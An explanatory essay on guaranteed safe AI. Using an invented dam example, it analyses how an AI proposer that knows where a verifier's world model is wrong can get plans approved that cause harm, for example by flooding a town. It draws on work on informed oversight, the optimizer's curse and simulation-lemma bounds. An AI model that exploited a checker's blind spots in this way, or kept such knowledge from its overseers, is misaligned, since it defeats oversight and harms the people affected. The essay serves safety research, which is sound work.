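# When an AI that proposes plans knows more about reality than the model that checks them

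## How plans are checked against a world model, and what it means for the proposer to know more

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for getting useful work out of a powerful AI system that nobody has good reason to trust. The system never acts on the world directly. It submits plans, a separate procedure checks each one against a mathematical model of the world, and only the plans that pass go ahead. The approach builds on formal verification, in which engineers prove that a program or circuit has some property instead of only testing it on examples. Engineers have used such proofs for aircraft controllers and for seL4, a small operating system kernel. Proponents hope to do the same for power grids and supply chains, with plans from an AI system whose inner workings remain opaque.

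Any model of a power grid or a river has errors. Mostly they matter only when someone runs into one by accident. But an AI system that predicts the world better than the model used to check its plans may be able to tell where the errors are, and a plan that relies on an error can pass the check and still do harm.

### The parts of the check

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named and defined the guaranteed safe AI family of approaches in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which describes three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states precisely which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows whether a plan meets the specification according to the world model. Below, *proposer* means the AI system that writes the plans, and *checking model* means the world model the verifier uses. The checking model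 can be anything from a trained black-box simulator to equations scientists have derived from physics.

The formal definition of a guaranteed safe AI system has four parts. A policy π takes everything observed and done so far and returns a probability distribution over the next action, so a plan that reacts to events is a policy. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, rather than just one, because the modellers may not know the odds. A specification ψ gives each pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1, which a verifier V computes or estimates. The system ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩ counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's result for π and m falls in a permissible range, for example a chance of disaster below one in a million.

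The actual world is not part of that bundle. It enters through a separate requirement in the definition, that the model should cover all future effects that matter to the specification. The verifier's proof is about the model and does not establish this requirement, so people have to establish it some other way. Nora Ammann (2025), one of the co-authors, conceded this limitation to critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, and *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), on AI agents that control physical machines, contains the same caveat about formal methods in general.

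Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to extend a proof about the model to the real world. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that provably meets the specification in the model for n steps should then meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% for a hundred steps and about 37% for a thousand. But ε has to hold along the path the plan takes, and the proposer could choose a plan whose path takes it where the model is wrong more often.

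Proofs are hard to find but easy to check, which is why the scheme can use an untrusted proposer. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, explained in a comment on Ammann's post that the AI system must supply a proof with its plan, and a gatekeeper must check the proof before the plan can affect anything. A proof checker can be a few hundred lines of code that humans wrote and can read. *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (2026) contains a small theorem about this kind of checking. The controller applies a proposed action only if the verifier admits it. If the verifier rejects the action outright, a trusted routine supplies a repair, and the verifier checks that too. Every action that takes effect therefore meets the constraints, whatever the proposer's skill or motives. The theorem assumes an exact verifier, which for a river would need an exact model of the river.

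### One reservoir, four schedules

In an invented example, the operator of a dam above a small town wants a schedule of water releases for three rainy days. Quantities are in millions of cubic metres, and flows are per day. According to the checking model, the reservoir now holds 80 and is full at 100, and at most 15 flows in each day. Below the dam, a tributary adds between 0 and 6 a day, and the river goes over the town's embankment when the flow exceeds 20. The safety specification is that the reservoir never overfills and the river never goes over the embankment. The verifier assumes the worst case, so it adds 6 to each day's release and checks whether the total exceeds 20.

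The model is wrong about the bridge, where gravel has built up since the last survey and the river now overflows the embankment at anything above 17. The tributary stays within the model's range and will carry 5 on the first day, 3 on the second and 1 on the third. The four schedules below each release 30 in total and keep the reservoir at or below 95, so whether a schedule works depends only on the river.

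| Releases on days 1, 2 and 3 | Highest flow at the town in the model (limit 20) | Highest real flow (limit 17) | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 10, 10 | 16 | 15 | Correct approval |
| 18, 6, 6 | 24 | 23 | Correct refusal |
| 14, 8, 8 | 20 | 19 | False approval |
| 8, 7, 15 | 21 | 16 | Needless refusal |

The proof for the schedule 14, 8, 8 is valid, and an auditor checking every line would find no error, but the town would still flood if the schedule were followed.

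The needless refusal, by contrast, happens because the model cautiously allows for 6 from the tributary on a day when the tributary carries 1. If all of a model's inaccuracies were cautious in this way, it would allow for everything that can really happen (a *sound overapproximation*). The check would then refuse some good plans but, given a correct specification, approve no harmful ones. With the gravel, the model is inaccurate in the other direction, because it fails to allow for something that can really happen.

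A false approval can also come from a gap in the specification. If the safety rules omit a campsite on the riverbank, the checker can approve a plan that floods it, even with a perfect model of the river. This problem is serious, but it is separate from the proposer knowing more than the checker's model about what the water will do.

Some needless refusals would remain even if the model were perfect. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers a gatekeeper that knows the rules, can read each program's code and has unlimited time. If its rulebook never approves an unsafe program and bases every approval on machine-checkable evidence, the rulebook leaves out some safe programs. A rulebook of n bits leaves out a safe program of about n bits. One example is a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and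 unlocks a safe only if it finds one. The program is harmless exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so certifying its safety would amount to proving the conjecture. Simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that such cases rarely turn up unless somebody constructs them. Pérez-Acle calls the obstacle "computational, not informational". In the reservoir example the obstacle is informational, because the arithmetic is trivial but the verifier lacks a fact about gravel.

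For such cases, Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a monitor that compares observations with the model while the plan runs and switches to a backup if they don't match. A gauge at the bridge would work as the monitor here, if the operator can still cut the release in time. Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the group drafted the paper, but he does not believe its core claims. In his reply to Ammann, he called monitoring an excellent idea and added that it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee.

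### What the proposer has to know

"The proposer knows more" can mean several things, and they have different consequences.

The proposer may know what will actually happen. Suppose it has seen recent photographs of the bridge, has worked out that the river now floods the town above 17, and has a good forecast for the tributary. It can then tell that any release above 12 on the first day causes a flood, but it can't tell from this alone which of those releases would pass the check. For example, a release of 18 would flood the town, but the verifier refuses it.

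The proposer may instead know what the checking model predicts, perhaps because it has read the code, and so know that releases up to 14 pass. Without the photographs, it does not know that anything is wrong with 14, so it might submit the schedule 14, 8, 8.

To exploit the model on purpose, the proposer needs to know where the model differs from reality in a way that affects the verdict. In this example, the difference matters for a narrow range of first-day releases, above 12 and up to 14, which pass the check but flood the town. In the definition's notation, this range is the set of policies that V approves relative to m but that violate ψ in the world. The proposer needs to identify only one policy in this set, and it doesn't have to be certain that the policy belongs there.

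A proposer can find the band by combining knowledge of the river with either knowledge of the checking model or a good guess about it. If the last river survey is public and predates the gravel, a proposer that has never seen the model can still guess that the model uses the old limit.

Another way is to run the model and the world side by side and see where they come apart. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a harmless version of this. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark made of small interactive games, and a coding agent writes a program that models the game it is playing. A helper program then carries out each plan both in the model and in the real game, compares the predicted screen with the real one after each step, and stops at the first mismatch, saving a record. The purpose is to repair the model. Still, a record of mismatches is a list of places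 where the model is wrong, and somebody who wanted to exploit the model would want the same list. (The agent can also bypass the helper program, since it has direct access to the game. In a safety arrangement that would defeat the purpose, because every output has to go through the verifier.)

The problem can arise even when the proposer is not better at everything. The checking model may predict rainfall and snowmelt far better than the proposer does, while only the proposer knows about the gravel. Ammann restricts the approach to AI systems that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. This seems sensible and rules out the most exotic surprises, but it leaves gaps like the gravel under a bridge, which involve no new physics. Most of what a checking model leaves out is probably similarly ordinary.

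### Knowing more and wanting harm

The proposer can cause a flood without being hostile. Suppose its task is to earn as much as possible from hydropower, using any schedule that passes the check, and electricity prices are highest on the first day. It will release 14 that day. It may well foresee the flood, but avoiding floods is not part of its task. The people who set the task were relying on the check to reject schedules that cause floods.

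Checks can do well against a planner that is hostile but has no extra knowledge. *When the World Is the Test Suite* gives figures for RoboGuard, a safeguard for robots in which a trusted language model turns safety rules into formal specifications and a controller reconciles a possibly malicious plan with them. Under the worst jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to drop its safety training), RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot executed from over 92% to below 3%. But a jailbreak changes the planner's goals without teaching it anything new about the world, so the result is little evidence of how well checks work against a planner that understands the world better than its checker.

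A proposer that knows more can also simply say so. If it reports the gravel and the operator changes the limit in the model from 20 to 17, the verifier will refuse 14, 8, 8 and still approve 10, 10, 10. Proponents of the approach want to use AI in much this way. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), the plan for a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had frontier AI working with humans to construct the gatekeeper. Ammann wants AI assistants that generate counterexamples to a draft model, so that human experts notice what they left out. She would not automate the modelling fully, because then an assistant's mistakes, or its scheming, could end up in the model. (The British programme has changed course since. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), now as its director, judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, and has moved the effort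 towards verification tools and making society more resilient.)

The same fact about gravel can lead to a flood or to a better model, depending on what the proposer does with it. Checking plans against a model was attractive because nobody had to find out what the proposer wants, but that matters again when the proposer knows more than the model contains.

### Informed oversight

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described this worry in 2016, before work on guaranteed safe AI, as the informed oversight problem. An overseer trains an agent by rewarding good actions, but the agent knows things about its actions that the overseer doesn't, so a bad action can earn a high reward. In his example, an agent has to produce original art, and the overseer can't tell whether a painting is original or a copy of something obscure. If the agent looked at the other painting while it worked, a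 record of what it looked at would help. If it memorised the painting during training, the knowledge is somewhere in its weights, and the overseer would need a new technique to extract it. To solve the problem, the overseer would have to work out everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is. Later work on eliciting latent knowledge, which tries to get an AI system to report what it knows, addresses the same problem.

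An overseer that is more intelligent than the agent may still lack a fact it needs to judge the agent's action. The LessWrong wiki entry *informed oversight* considers letting the overseer see the agent's thought processes, so that it can judge an action using all the information the agent has. But the overseer then has to understand something about how the agent's mind works.

Checking plans against a model is easier than Christiano's problem in one respect, because a verifier can reject any plan it cannot prove safe, while his overseer has to give every action some score. Being able to reject plans doesn't help with the schedule 14, 8, 8, though, because the verifier can prove that schedule safe. Checking plans is harder in another respect, because Christiano hoped for an overseer smarter than the agent, while here the overseer's knowledge is a fixed model, and the proposer now knows more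 than that model contains.

Christiano also suggested a standard short of perfection. A reward function will never capture everything people want, but it might be enough if the agent, given two outcomes with the same expected reward, cannot predict which one people would prefer. In the reservoir example, the checking model could contain errors as long as the proposer couldn't predict which approved schedules are affected by them. The gravel would still be there, and an unlucky schedule could still flood the town, but only about as often as ordinary schedules release more than 12 on a day like the first.

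## How better knowledge turns random errors into chosen ones

There is gravel under the bridge and the limit in the checking model is outdated, so how often the town floods depends on how the proposer arrives at its schedules. Suppose three proposers submit plans to the same verifier, which checks them all with this flawed model.

A *blind* proposer picks among the approved plans without regard to the model's errors. It might repeat last year's schedules or draw plans at random. It picks a falsely approved plan about as often as such plans occur among those it draws from.

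A *searching* proposer looks for the plan that scores highest in the checking model, such as the approved schedule with the most hydropower revenue. It knows nothing about the river beyond what the model contains.

An *informed* proposer also knows something about what the river will really do, so it has some idea which approved schedules would flood the town.

Searching changes which of the model's errors matter, even though the searching proposer, like the blind one, has no private information and no harmful goal.

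### Searching a flawed model

Suppose someone estimates the value of several options, and the estimates are right on average but noisy. The option with the highest estimate is probably one whose estimate came out too high, so whoever picks it should expect some disappointment. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their result that, with ten equally good options and independent, normally distributed errors, the chosen option's estimate is too high by 1.54 standard deviations on average. The curse arises because the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, while its true value is no higher. So its overestimate is at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero. Errors that all the options share, such as a wrong electricity price, make the curse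 milder.

A safety check gives search another way to run into errors, because maximising revenue under a limit tends to produce plans that reach the limit. In the model, the schedule 14, 8, 8 takes the river to exactly the limit of 20, which leaves no room for an error in that limit. The schedule 10, 10, 10 peaks at 16 there, which is still below the real limit of 17.

A model that is accurate on average can still greatly overestimate the benefit of a policy chosen with it. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated the placement of refugees in cities so that no policy could raise expected employment above the level achieved by random placement. They used a predictive model to optimise the placements, then used a model to evaluate the result, as published studies do. The evaluation showed a gain of around 60%, when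 the true gain was zero. Their theoretical examples show that large false gains can appear even if the model is accurate on unseen data, and even if analysts train separate models to choose and evaluate the policy.

That separate evaluation model is in much the same position as a checking model. It can fail because both models have similar biases in situations that past data barely cover, and an optimised policy can lead to those situations far more often than past decisions did.

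Retrying can have a similar effect. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) consider a proposer whose candidate actions are all unsafe and a verifier that wrongly admits each one with probability 5%. If the proposer keeps submitting candidates until one passes, and the verifier's mistakes are independent, the probability that an unsafe action gets through is 40% within ten tries and 92% within fifty. This can happen even if the proposer has no bad intent and no information about where the verifier makes mistakes.

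How well the result applies to a fixed checking model depends on how much the mistakes overlap. For example, the verifier refuses every schedule that releases 18 on the first day, whatever the proposer chooses for the other two days, so trying fifty of these schedules is no better than trying one.

### What knowledge adds

Suppose the verifier approves 100,000 plans, and 100 of them are false approvals. A blind proposer then does harm 0.1% of the time. An informed proposer has a signal, perhaps from satellite photographs, that flags 90% of the false approvals and wrongly flags 1% of the 99,900 sound plans. It flags 1,089 plans in total, of which 90 are false approvals and 999 are sound.

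| | False approvals | Sound plans | Total | Share that does harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 | 8.3% |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 | 0.01% |
| All approved plans | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 | 0.1% |

If the proposer picks at random from the flagged plans, 8.3% of its picks do harm, compared with about 0.01% if it picks from the others. Relative to the blind proposer, the same signal therefore raises the risk of harm about 83-fold or lowers it about tenfold, depending on the proposer's aim. An operator who adopts a new plan every three days would see a flood about every five weeks in the first case and about every eighty years in the second. With the blind proposer, floods would come about every eight years.

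Eleven out of twelve plans that the signal flags in this example are sound, so a proposer can be a serious danger even when it is usually wrong about where the errors are.

With perfect knowledge, the rate is either 100% or zero, and it no longer depends on how many errors the model has. For a blind proposer, fixing 90 of the 100 false approvals cuts the rate about tenfold. For a proposer with the imperfect signal, the same repair cuts it from 8.3% to about 0.9%. But a hostile proposer with perfect knowledge needs only one false approval, so fixing 99 of the 100 would not change the rate.

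Wan and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their setting, the verifier computes a set of admissible actions, and the proposer can see both that set and the true state of the world. The worst-case probability that an unsafe action goes ahead then equals the probability that the set contains any unsafe actions, whether one or many.

Doing harm also takes less knowledge than preventing it, because a hostile proposer needs to recognise only a few errors reliably, while a well-meaning one has to recognise most of them to make much difference. A proposer that recognises only 10% of the false approvals and wrongly flags one sound plan in a thousand would flag 10 false approvals and about 100 sound plans. If it picks from these, it does harm 9% of the time, slightly more often than the proposer in the table. If it avoids them, the rate only falls from 0.1% to 0.09%, because it still can't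 recognise the other 90 false approvals.

Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains a standard remedy for the optimizer's curse. Before choosing, the analyst treats each estimate as noisy evidence and moves it towards a prior expectation, by an amount that depends on how noisy the estimates are. Given a sensible prior, this works when the chooser has only the estimates to go on. But an informed proposer chooses partly based on the errors, so the estimate for the plan it submits may be wrong by much more than the correction allows for.

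### When the proposer can exploit the model

A proposer can exploit the checking model on purpose if three conditions hold:

- There is a false approval among the plans available to it.
- It can tell where that false approval is, at least better than chance.
- Its objective scores that plan above the honest ones, meaning the plans that really are as safe as the model predicts.

If there are no false approvals, it doesn't matter what the proposer knows or wants, and even an imperfect model can meet this condition. Suppose the dam's gates can release at most 12 a day. Over these three days the tributary really adds at most 5, so the river at the town never rises above 17. The model's limit of 20 is still wrong, but no schedule the dam can carry out would flood the town. Counting on this kind of luck would be unwise with a large set of plans, because *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*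 (2026) proves that nearly any imperfect model ranks some plans in the wrong order if the set is rich enough.

If there are false approvals but the proposer has no idea which schedules they are, even a hostile proposer can only pick at random, which does harm 0.1% of the time in the example. Total ignorance is probably rare, though, because even without photographs of the bridge, a proposer can work out that schedules close to a limit are more likely to be false approvals than schedules far below it. A searching proposer may also land on a false approval without recognising it and flood the town by accident.

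In the remaining case, the proposer knows about the gravel and prefers to keep the town dry. It picks another schedule, so the operator is better off than with a proposer that doesn't know about the gravel.

Even a proposer with nothing against the town may flood it. Suppose the releases must add up to 30 and the proposer cares only about revenue. A unit of water earns 60 on the first day and 50 on each of the other two. The schedule 14, 8, 8 floods the town and earns 1,640. The best schedule that would really keep the town dry, 12, 9, 9, earns 1,620. The proposer therefore chooses the schedule that floods the town, because it earns 1.2% more.

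If the high price moves to the third day, the same proposer can earn 1,640 with the schedule 8, 8, 14. This schedule also passes the check, and the river peaks at a harmless 15 because the tributary carries only 1 by then. The change in the electricity price keeps the town dry, as the proposer still gives no weight to floods and has the same knowledge of the river.

An indifferent proposer is therefore dangerous wherever the harmful plan happens to use fewer resources. This is likely to be common, because precautions take money or time. Where the model wrongly represents a precaution as unnecessary, the plan that skips it will tend to use fewer resources.

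With the original prices, however, very little concern for the town would be enough to change the outcome. A proposer that knew about the gravel and counted a flood as a loss of 21 would release 12 on the first day instead of 14. If it didn't know about the gravel, it would still release 14, however large a loss it assigned to a flood.

### Why failure rates stop applying

Engineers often judge a system by how frequently it fails in use. For safety equipment that has to act on demand, Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives a simplified formula:

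probability of dangerous failure = Σ P(x) · F(x)

Here x ranges over all the demands that can occur. P(x) is the probability of demand x in ordinary use, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails dangerously on that demand and 0 if it doesn't.

A fault adds little to this sum if only rare demands trigger it. Zhao recounts a classic study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. It therefore makes sense for a maintainer with limited time to leave the 5,000-year faults alone.

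That advice assumes that nothing selects for the fault. Demands normally come from weather and customers, regardless of where the faults are. When the inputs are plans, the proposer supplies them and so determines P. A blind proposer spreads P evenly over the 100,000 approved plans, and the formula gives 0.1%. A proposer that picks only from the 1,089 flagged plans puts all of P on those, and the same formula with the same F gives 8.3%. The formula is still correct, but engineers measured the failure rate under a different P. If the proposer can recognise and bring about the conditions that trigger a 5,000-year fault, the failure can come in the first week. Zhao makes a similar reservation about attackers, who can adapt their inputs to the defences.

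More random testing doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the operator tests 3,000 approved plans, drawn at random, and none of them does harm. The operator can then be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of the approved plans are harmful. This is a good result for a blind proposer, but up to about 100 of the 100,000 approved plans could still be harmful.

People in computer security have long made this distinction. Schneier's *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* contrasts "Murphy's computer", where things go wrong at random, with Satan's computer, where an intelligent adversary makes them go wrong at the worst time. Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* says such a computer gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

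The same difficulty comes up in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), a draft argument for the safety of an AI system whose training relies on humans judging debates. One step in the argument is that it is enough for the system to answer correctly most of the time. The main way this could fail is for the system to place its few errors where the human judges can't catch them.

The modellers could instead try to estimate which errors a proposer would use and calculate a new failure rate from that. Terrorism analysts have argued over a similar idea. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example in which attack A has a 30% probability of success and attack B has 60%, and both sides know this. The defender can protect heavily against one attack or lightly against both. Since B looks better for the attacker, the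 defender protects against B.

But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. With probability 40%, the attacker learns that it wouldn't and switches to A, which is unprotected if the defender has put everything into B. Heavy protection against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while light protection against both saves 576,000. The defender's probabilities were correct given what the defender knew, but the attacker acted on information the defender lacked. This is a reason to spread survey work for a checking model over many parts of the river rather than concentrate it on the part that looks least reliable to the modellers.

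A critic objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts can't do this when the terrorists know more than the analysts do. The modellers have the same problem with the gravel. If they knew enough to predict that a proposer would use it, they could correct the limit.

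Brown and Cox also argue that better information for attackers may reduce the threat. An attacker who can find out about both A and B will not attack in the 28% of cases where neither would work. There are then fewer attacks, but all of them succeed, and by Brown and Cox's own numbers the chance of a successful attack before any protection rises from 60% to 72%. An operator who judges a proposer by how many of its plans the verifier refuses could make a similar mistake, because a proposer that has learned where the model is wrong no longer needs to submit plans that fail the check.

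## What has been proved about planning with an imperfect model

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, a paper from May 2026, proves that nearly every imperfect model ranks some plans in the wrong order. Ranking plans in the wrong order is not quite the same as approving a plan that should be rejected. An older result, the simulation lemma, limits how wrong a model can be about any plan. That limit holds however much the proposer knows, but calculating it requires a number that ordinary testing doesn't supply.

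### Two plans in the wrong order

The theorems concern Markov decision processes, the usual mathematical setting for reinforcement learning (training by reward). A system is in one of finitely many states. In each state the policy chooses an action, possibly at random, and the action earns a reward. A transition model gives the probability of each possible next state. The value J(π) of a policy π is its average total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1.

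A model is *exploitable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_real(π) > J_real(π′) and J_model(π′) > J_model(π).

So π is better in reality, but π′ is better according to the model. Two of the reservoir schedules form such a pair if a lower peak flow at the town is better. In the model, (14, 8, 8) peaks at 20 and (8, 7, 15) peaks at 21, so (14, 8, 8) looks better. In reality, (14, 8, 8) peaks at 19 and (8, 7, 15) peaks at 16.

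This definition concerns rankings, but a verifier doesn't rank plans. If we remove the schedule 8, 7, 15, the other three have the same order in the model (16, 20, 24) as in reality (15, 19, 23), so the smaller set contains no exploitation. The verifier still approves 14, 8, 8, and the town still floods, because the limit is wrong. Conversely, a model can put two harmless plans in the wrong order without causing a flood. The ranking theorems therefore matter most for a proposer that maximises a score in the model, and false approvals need a separate argument.

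### Why wrong orders are almost unavoidable

Under the main theorem, the model is exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that the set includes some policy and every sufficiently small adjustment of its action probabilities. The theorem excludes two degenerate cases: the model or reality gives every policy the same value, or the model and reality rank all policies alike.

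Suppose a policy for the dam has two adjustable probabilities, one for releasing water early before a storm and one for holding water back when the tributary is high. In the model, each extra percentage point of early release adds 2 units of value, and each extra point of holding back adds 1. In reality, early release adds 1 and holding back adds 2. Both increases help in the model and in reality. But raising early release by 4 points and cutting holding back by 3 changes the value by 4 × 2 − 3 × 1 = +5 in the model and by 4 × 1 − 3 × 2 = −2 in reality. The policies before and after this change are an exploiting pair.

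The vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2) are the gradients of the two value functions. Whenever they point in different directions, some adjustment raises the value in the model and lowers it in reality. To avoid this, the gradients would have to point in the same direction at every policy in the open set, except where one of them is zero. The harder half of the proof shows that all policies would then have the same ranking in the model as in reality. It relies on the fact that a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, so agreement throughout a small region extends to all policies.

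Reversals can occur even among policies that a sensible planner would submit. The theorem applies to any set of policies that leaves room for small adjustments. This includes the set of policies whose value is within a fixed distance of the best, however small that distance, and the set of policies that take one favoured action in each state at least 99.9% of the time. An operator who accepts only near-optimal plans therefore can't rely on the model to rank them correctly. If the operator uses the model to judge which plans are near-optimal, two plans that look almost equally good may also differ greatly in real value.

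The theorem doesn't apply to policies that involve no randomness and depend only on the current state. With finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many such policies, so they don't form a continuous range. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't apply to release schedules set in whole millions of cubic metres.

Skalse and co-authors proved in 2022 that, apart from degenerate cases, for any finite set of policies some other useful reward function ranks them differently from the true one without reversing any pair. The two rankings differ only in which policies are tied. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that an alternative transition model like this doesn't always exist. Its counterexample has two states, and one action in each earns a reward of 1. One policy always takes the rewarded action, another never does, and a third does so in only one state. Every possible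 transition model ranks these three policies in the same order.

This is hardly alarming, since no model could mislead anyone about those three policies. It is still unknown whether some condition on the task and the policies would restore the guarantee. A particular finite list may or may not contain a reversal, and the only way to find out is to compare the model with reality on that list.

### The safe horizon

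Many reversals will be too small to matter. The paper therefore also defines a graded version, in which a model is ε-exploitable if both gaps in the definition are larger than a tolerance ε. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so a tolerance of 1 is the most that a single step can be worth. No policies are ε-exploitable as long as the effective horizon is no longer than the *safe horizon*

H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2.

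The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that count. With γ = 0.9 it is 10.

The model's worst-case error, δ, is the largest *total variation distance* between the model's distribution over next states and the real one, across all states and actions. This distance is the most that any event's probability differs between the two distributions.

With a tolerance of 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A worst-case error of 0.01 then gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 gives 101. Reducing the error by a factor of 100 therefore makes the safe horizon about nine times as long.

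The formula follows from the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 and which Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, sharpened. Imagine running the same policy in the model and in reality, from the same starting state. After one step, the two distributions over states still overlap by at least 1 − δ. After two steps they overlap by at least (1 − δ)², and after t steps by at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. Only the part that no longer overlaps can make the rewards differ. Adding up the steps, and writing h for the effective horizon, the model's error about the value of any policy is at most

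h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

For h = 11 and δ = 0.01, this is 11 − 11/1.1 = 1. A reversal with both gaps above 1 would need the errors about the two policies to total more than 2, which is impossible if neither error exceeds 1.

The sharper bound matters for long horizons. With h = 101 and δ = 0.01, the original lemma allows an error of 101, which is the largest value any policy can have, so it rules nothing out. The new bound allows 50.5. Lobel and Parr prove that no better bound is possible in general, because some pairs of models reach it exactly. For a particular model, the bound can still be very loose. In one example from *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, with an effective horizon of 10 and a worst-case error of 0.81, the largest reversal was 0.66, while the bound allowed 8.79.

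### The margin for a pass-or-fail check

A verifier needs the probability of harm rather than a ranking, and the overlap argument also bounds the error in that probability. In *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, Bian and Abate (2017) proved that if each step's predicted distribution is off by at most d, the probability of any event within T steps is off by at most 1 − (1 − d)ᵀ, which is never more than T × d. Their proof is for systems with no choices left to make, but they note that it extends to systems with choices if the error stays within d for every choice. The bound then holds for every plan.

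With d = 0.0001 and T = 100, the margin is 1 percentage point. An operator who can accept a 3% chance of harm would set the verifier to refuse any plan whose chance of harm in the model exceeds 2%. Every approved plan then has a real chance of harm of at most 3%, even if the proposer knows every error in the model and submits the plan on which the model is most wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues' bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ has the same form. The worry about that bound was that a proposer could choose a path along which the model is wrong more often. A limit on the error for every action in every state removes that worry.

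The margin becomes restrictive when the permitted risk is small. To keep the chance of disaster below one in a million over a hundred steps, d would have to be below about one in a hundred million, and even then only plans with almost no risk in the model would pass.

Long plans are also a problem. In *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024) point out that the bound quickly approaches 1 as the number of steps grows, and that it can fail completely without a time limit. In their example, three states have transition probabilities that differ by an arbitrarily small amount, but the chances of ever reaching a given outcome from them are 0, ½ and 1. If the model leaves out an event that has a tiny chance of happening at each step, that event can become nearly certain in a plan that never ends.

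If a plan has no fixed end but the danger eventually passes, the model's estimate of the chance of harm is still off by at most d times the average number of steps until the harm has either happened or become impossible. This bound requires the model to be right about which states make harm impossible.

### Average error and worst-case error

For the reservoir model, d is 1, because when the river flows at 19, the model gives flooding a probability of 0 and the true probability is 1. Over three days, T × d is 3. This margin of 300 percentage points guarantees nothing, since two probabilities can never differ by more than 100. The bound would be the same even if the model were nearly perfect about everything else.

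A test on ordinary data instead measures the average error over the situations that come up in ordinary use. Suppose the operator has corrected the limit, and the model is now perfect except when the reservoir is below 30. Below that level, the exposed bank collapses and sends a wave over the dam into the town, which the model leaves out. In ordinary operation the water is that low on one day in 100,000.

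The average error is then 0.00001 per day. Someone who mistook this for the worst-case error would calculate a margin of 0.1 percentage points for a hundred-day plan. A test on 10,000 days of records, about 27 years, would probably not reveal the mistake, because there is a 90% chance that the records include no day on which the model is wrong.

A proposer that knows about the bank can lower the water level. In dry weather, inflow is 5 a day, so releasing 10 a day takes the reservoir from 80 to 25 in eleven days, while the river at the town stays far below its limit.

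| | Ordinary hundred-day plan | Plan that lowers the reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| Share of days in the faulty state | 0.001% | 1% |
| Average model error along the plan's path | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| Chance of a flood in the model | 0 | 0 |
| Real chance of a flood | about 0.1% | 100% |

The table counts one day in the faulty state for the second plan because the collapse is immediate. With the same model, the second plan's average error is a thousand times the ordinary plan's.

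In *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2012) prove a guarantee that multiplies the average error by a factor for this effect. The factor is the largest ratio, over all pairs of state and action, between how often the policy visits a pair and how often that pair appears in the data. Here it is 1% divided by 0.001%, or 1,000. For a pass-or-fail check over a hundred days, the guarantee limits the error to 1,000 × 0.00001 × 100 = 1, or 100 percentage points, which rules nothing out. The model's error in this case is in fact 100 percentage points.

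Other versions of the lemma also depend on the policy. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) averages the error over the states the policy itself visits in the model. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version with an extra term for how far the policy departs from the one that collected the data. An operator can calculate these quantities for a known policy, at least if the error in each state is known, but nobody can measure them in advance for whatever policy a proposer may submit.

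Ross and Bagnell add that a planner without any inside knowledge may also head for a region where the model is wrong, if the model has little data about that region and underestimates the costs there. Collecting data evenly over all states and actions helps, but the guarantee then weakens as the number of states and actions grows. They prefer to run each new policy in the real system, record what happens and refit the model. They tested this method on a simulated helicopter, where crashes do no harm, but running a new policy on a real dam could cause a flood on the first run.

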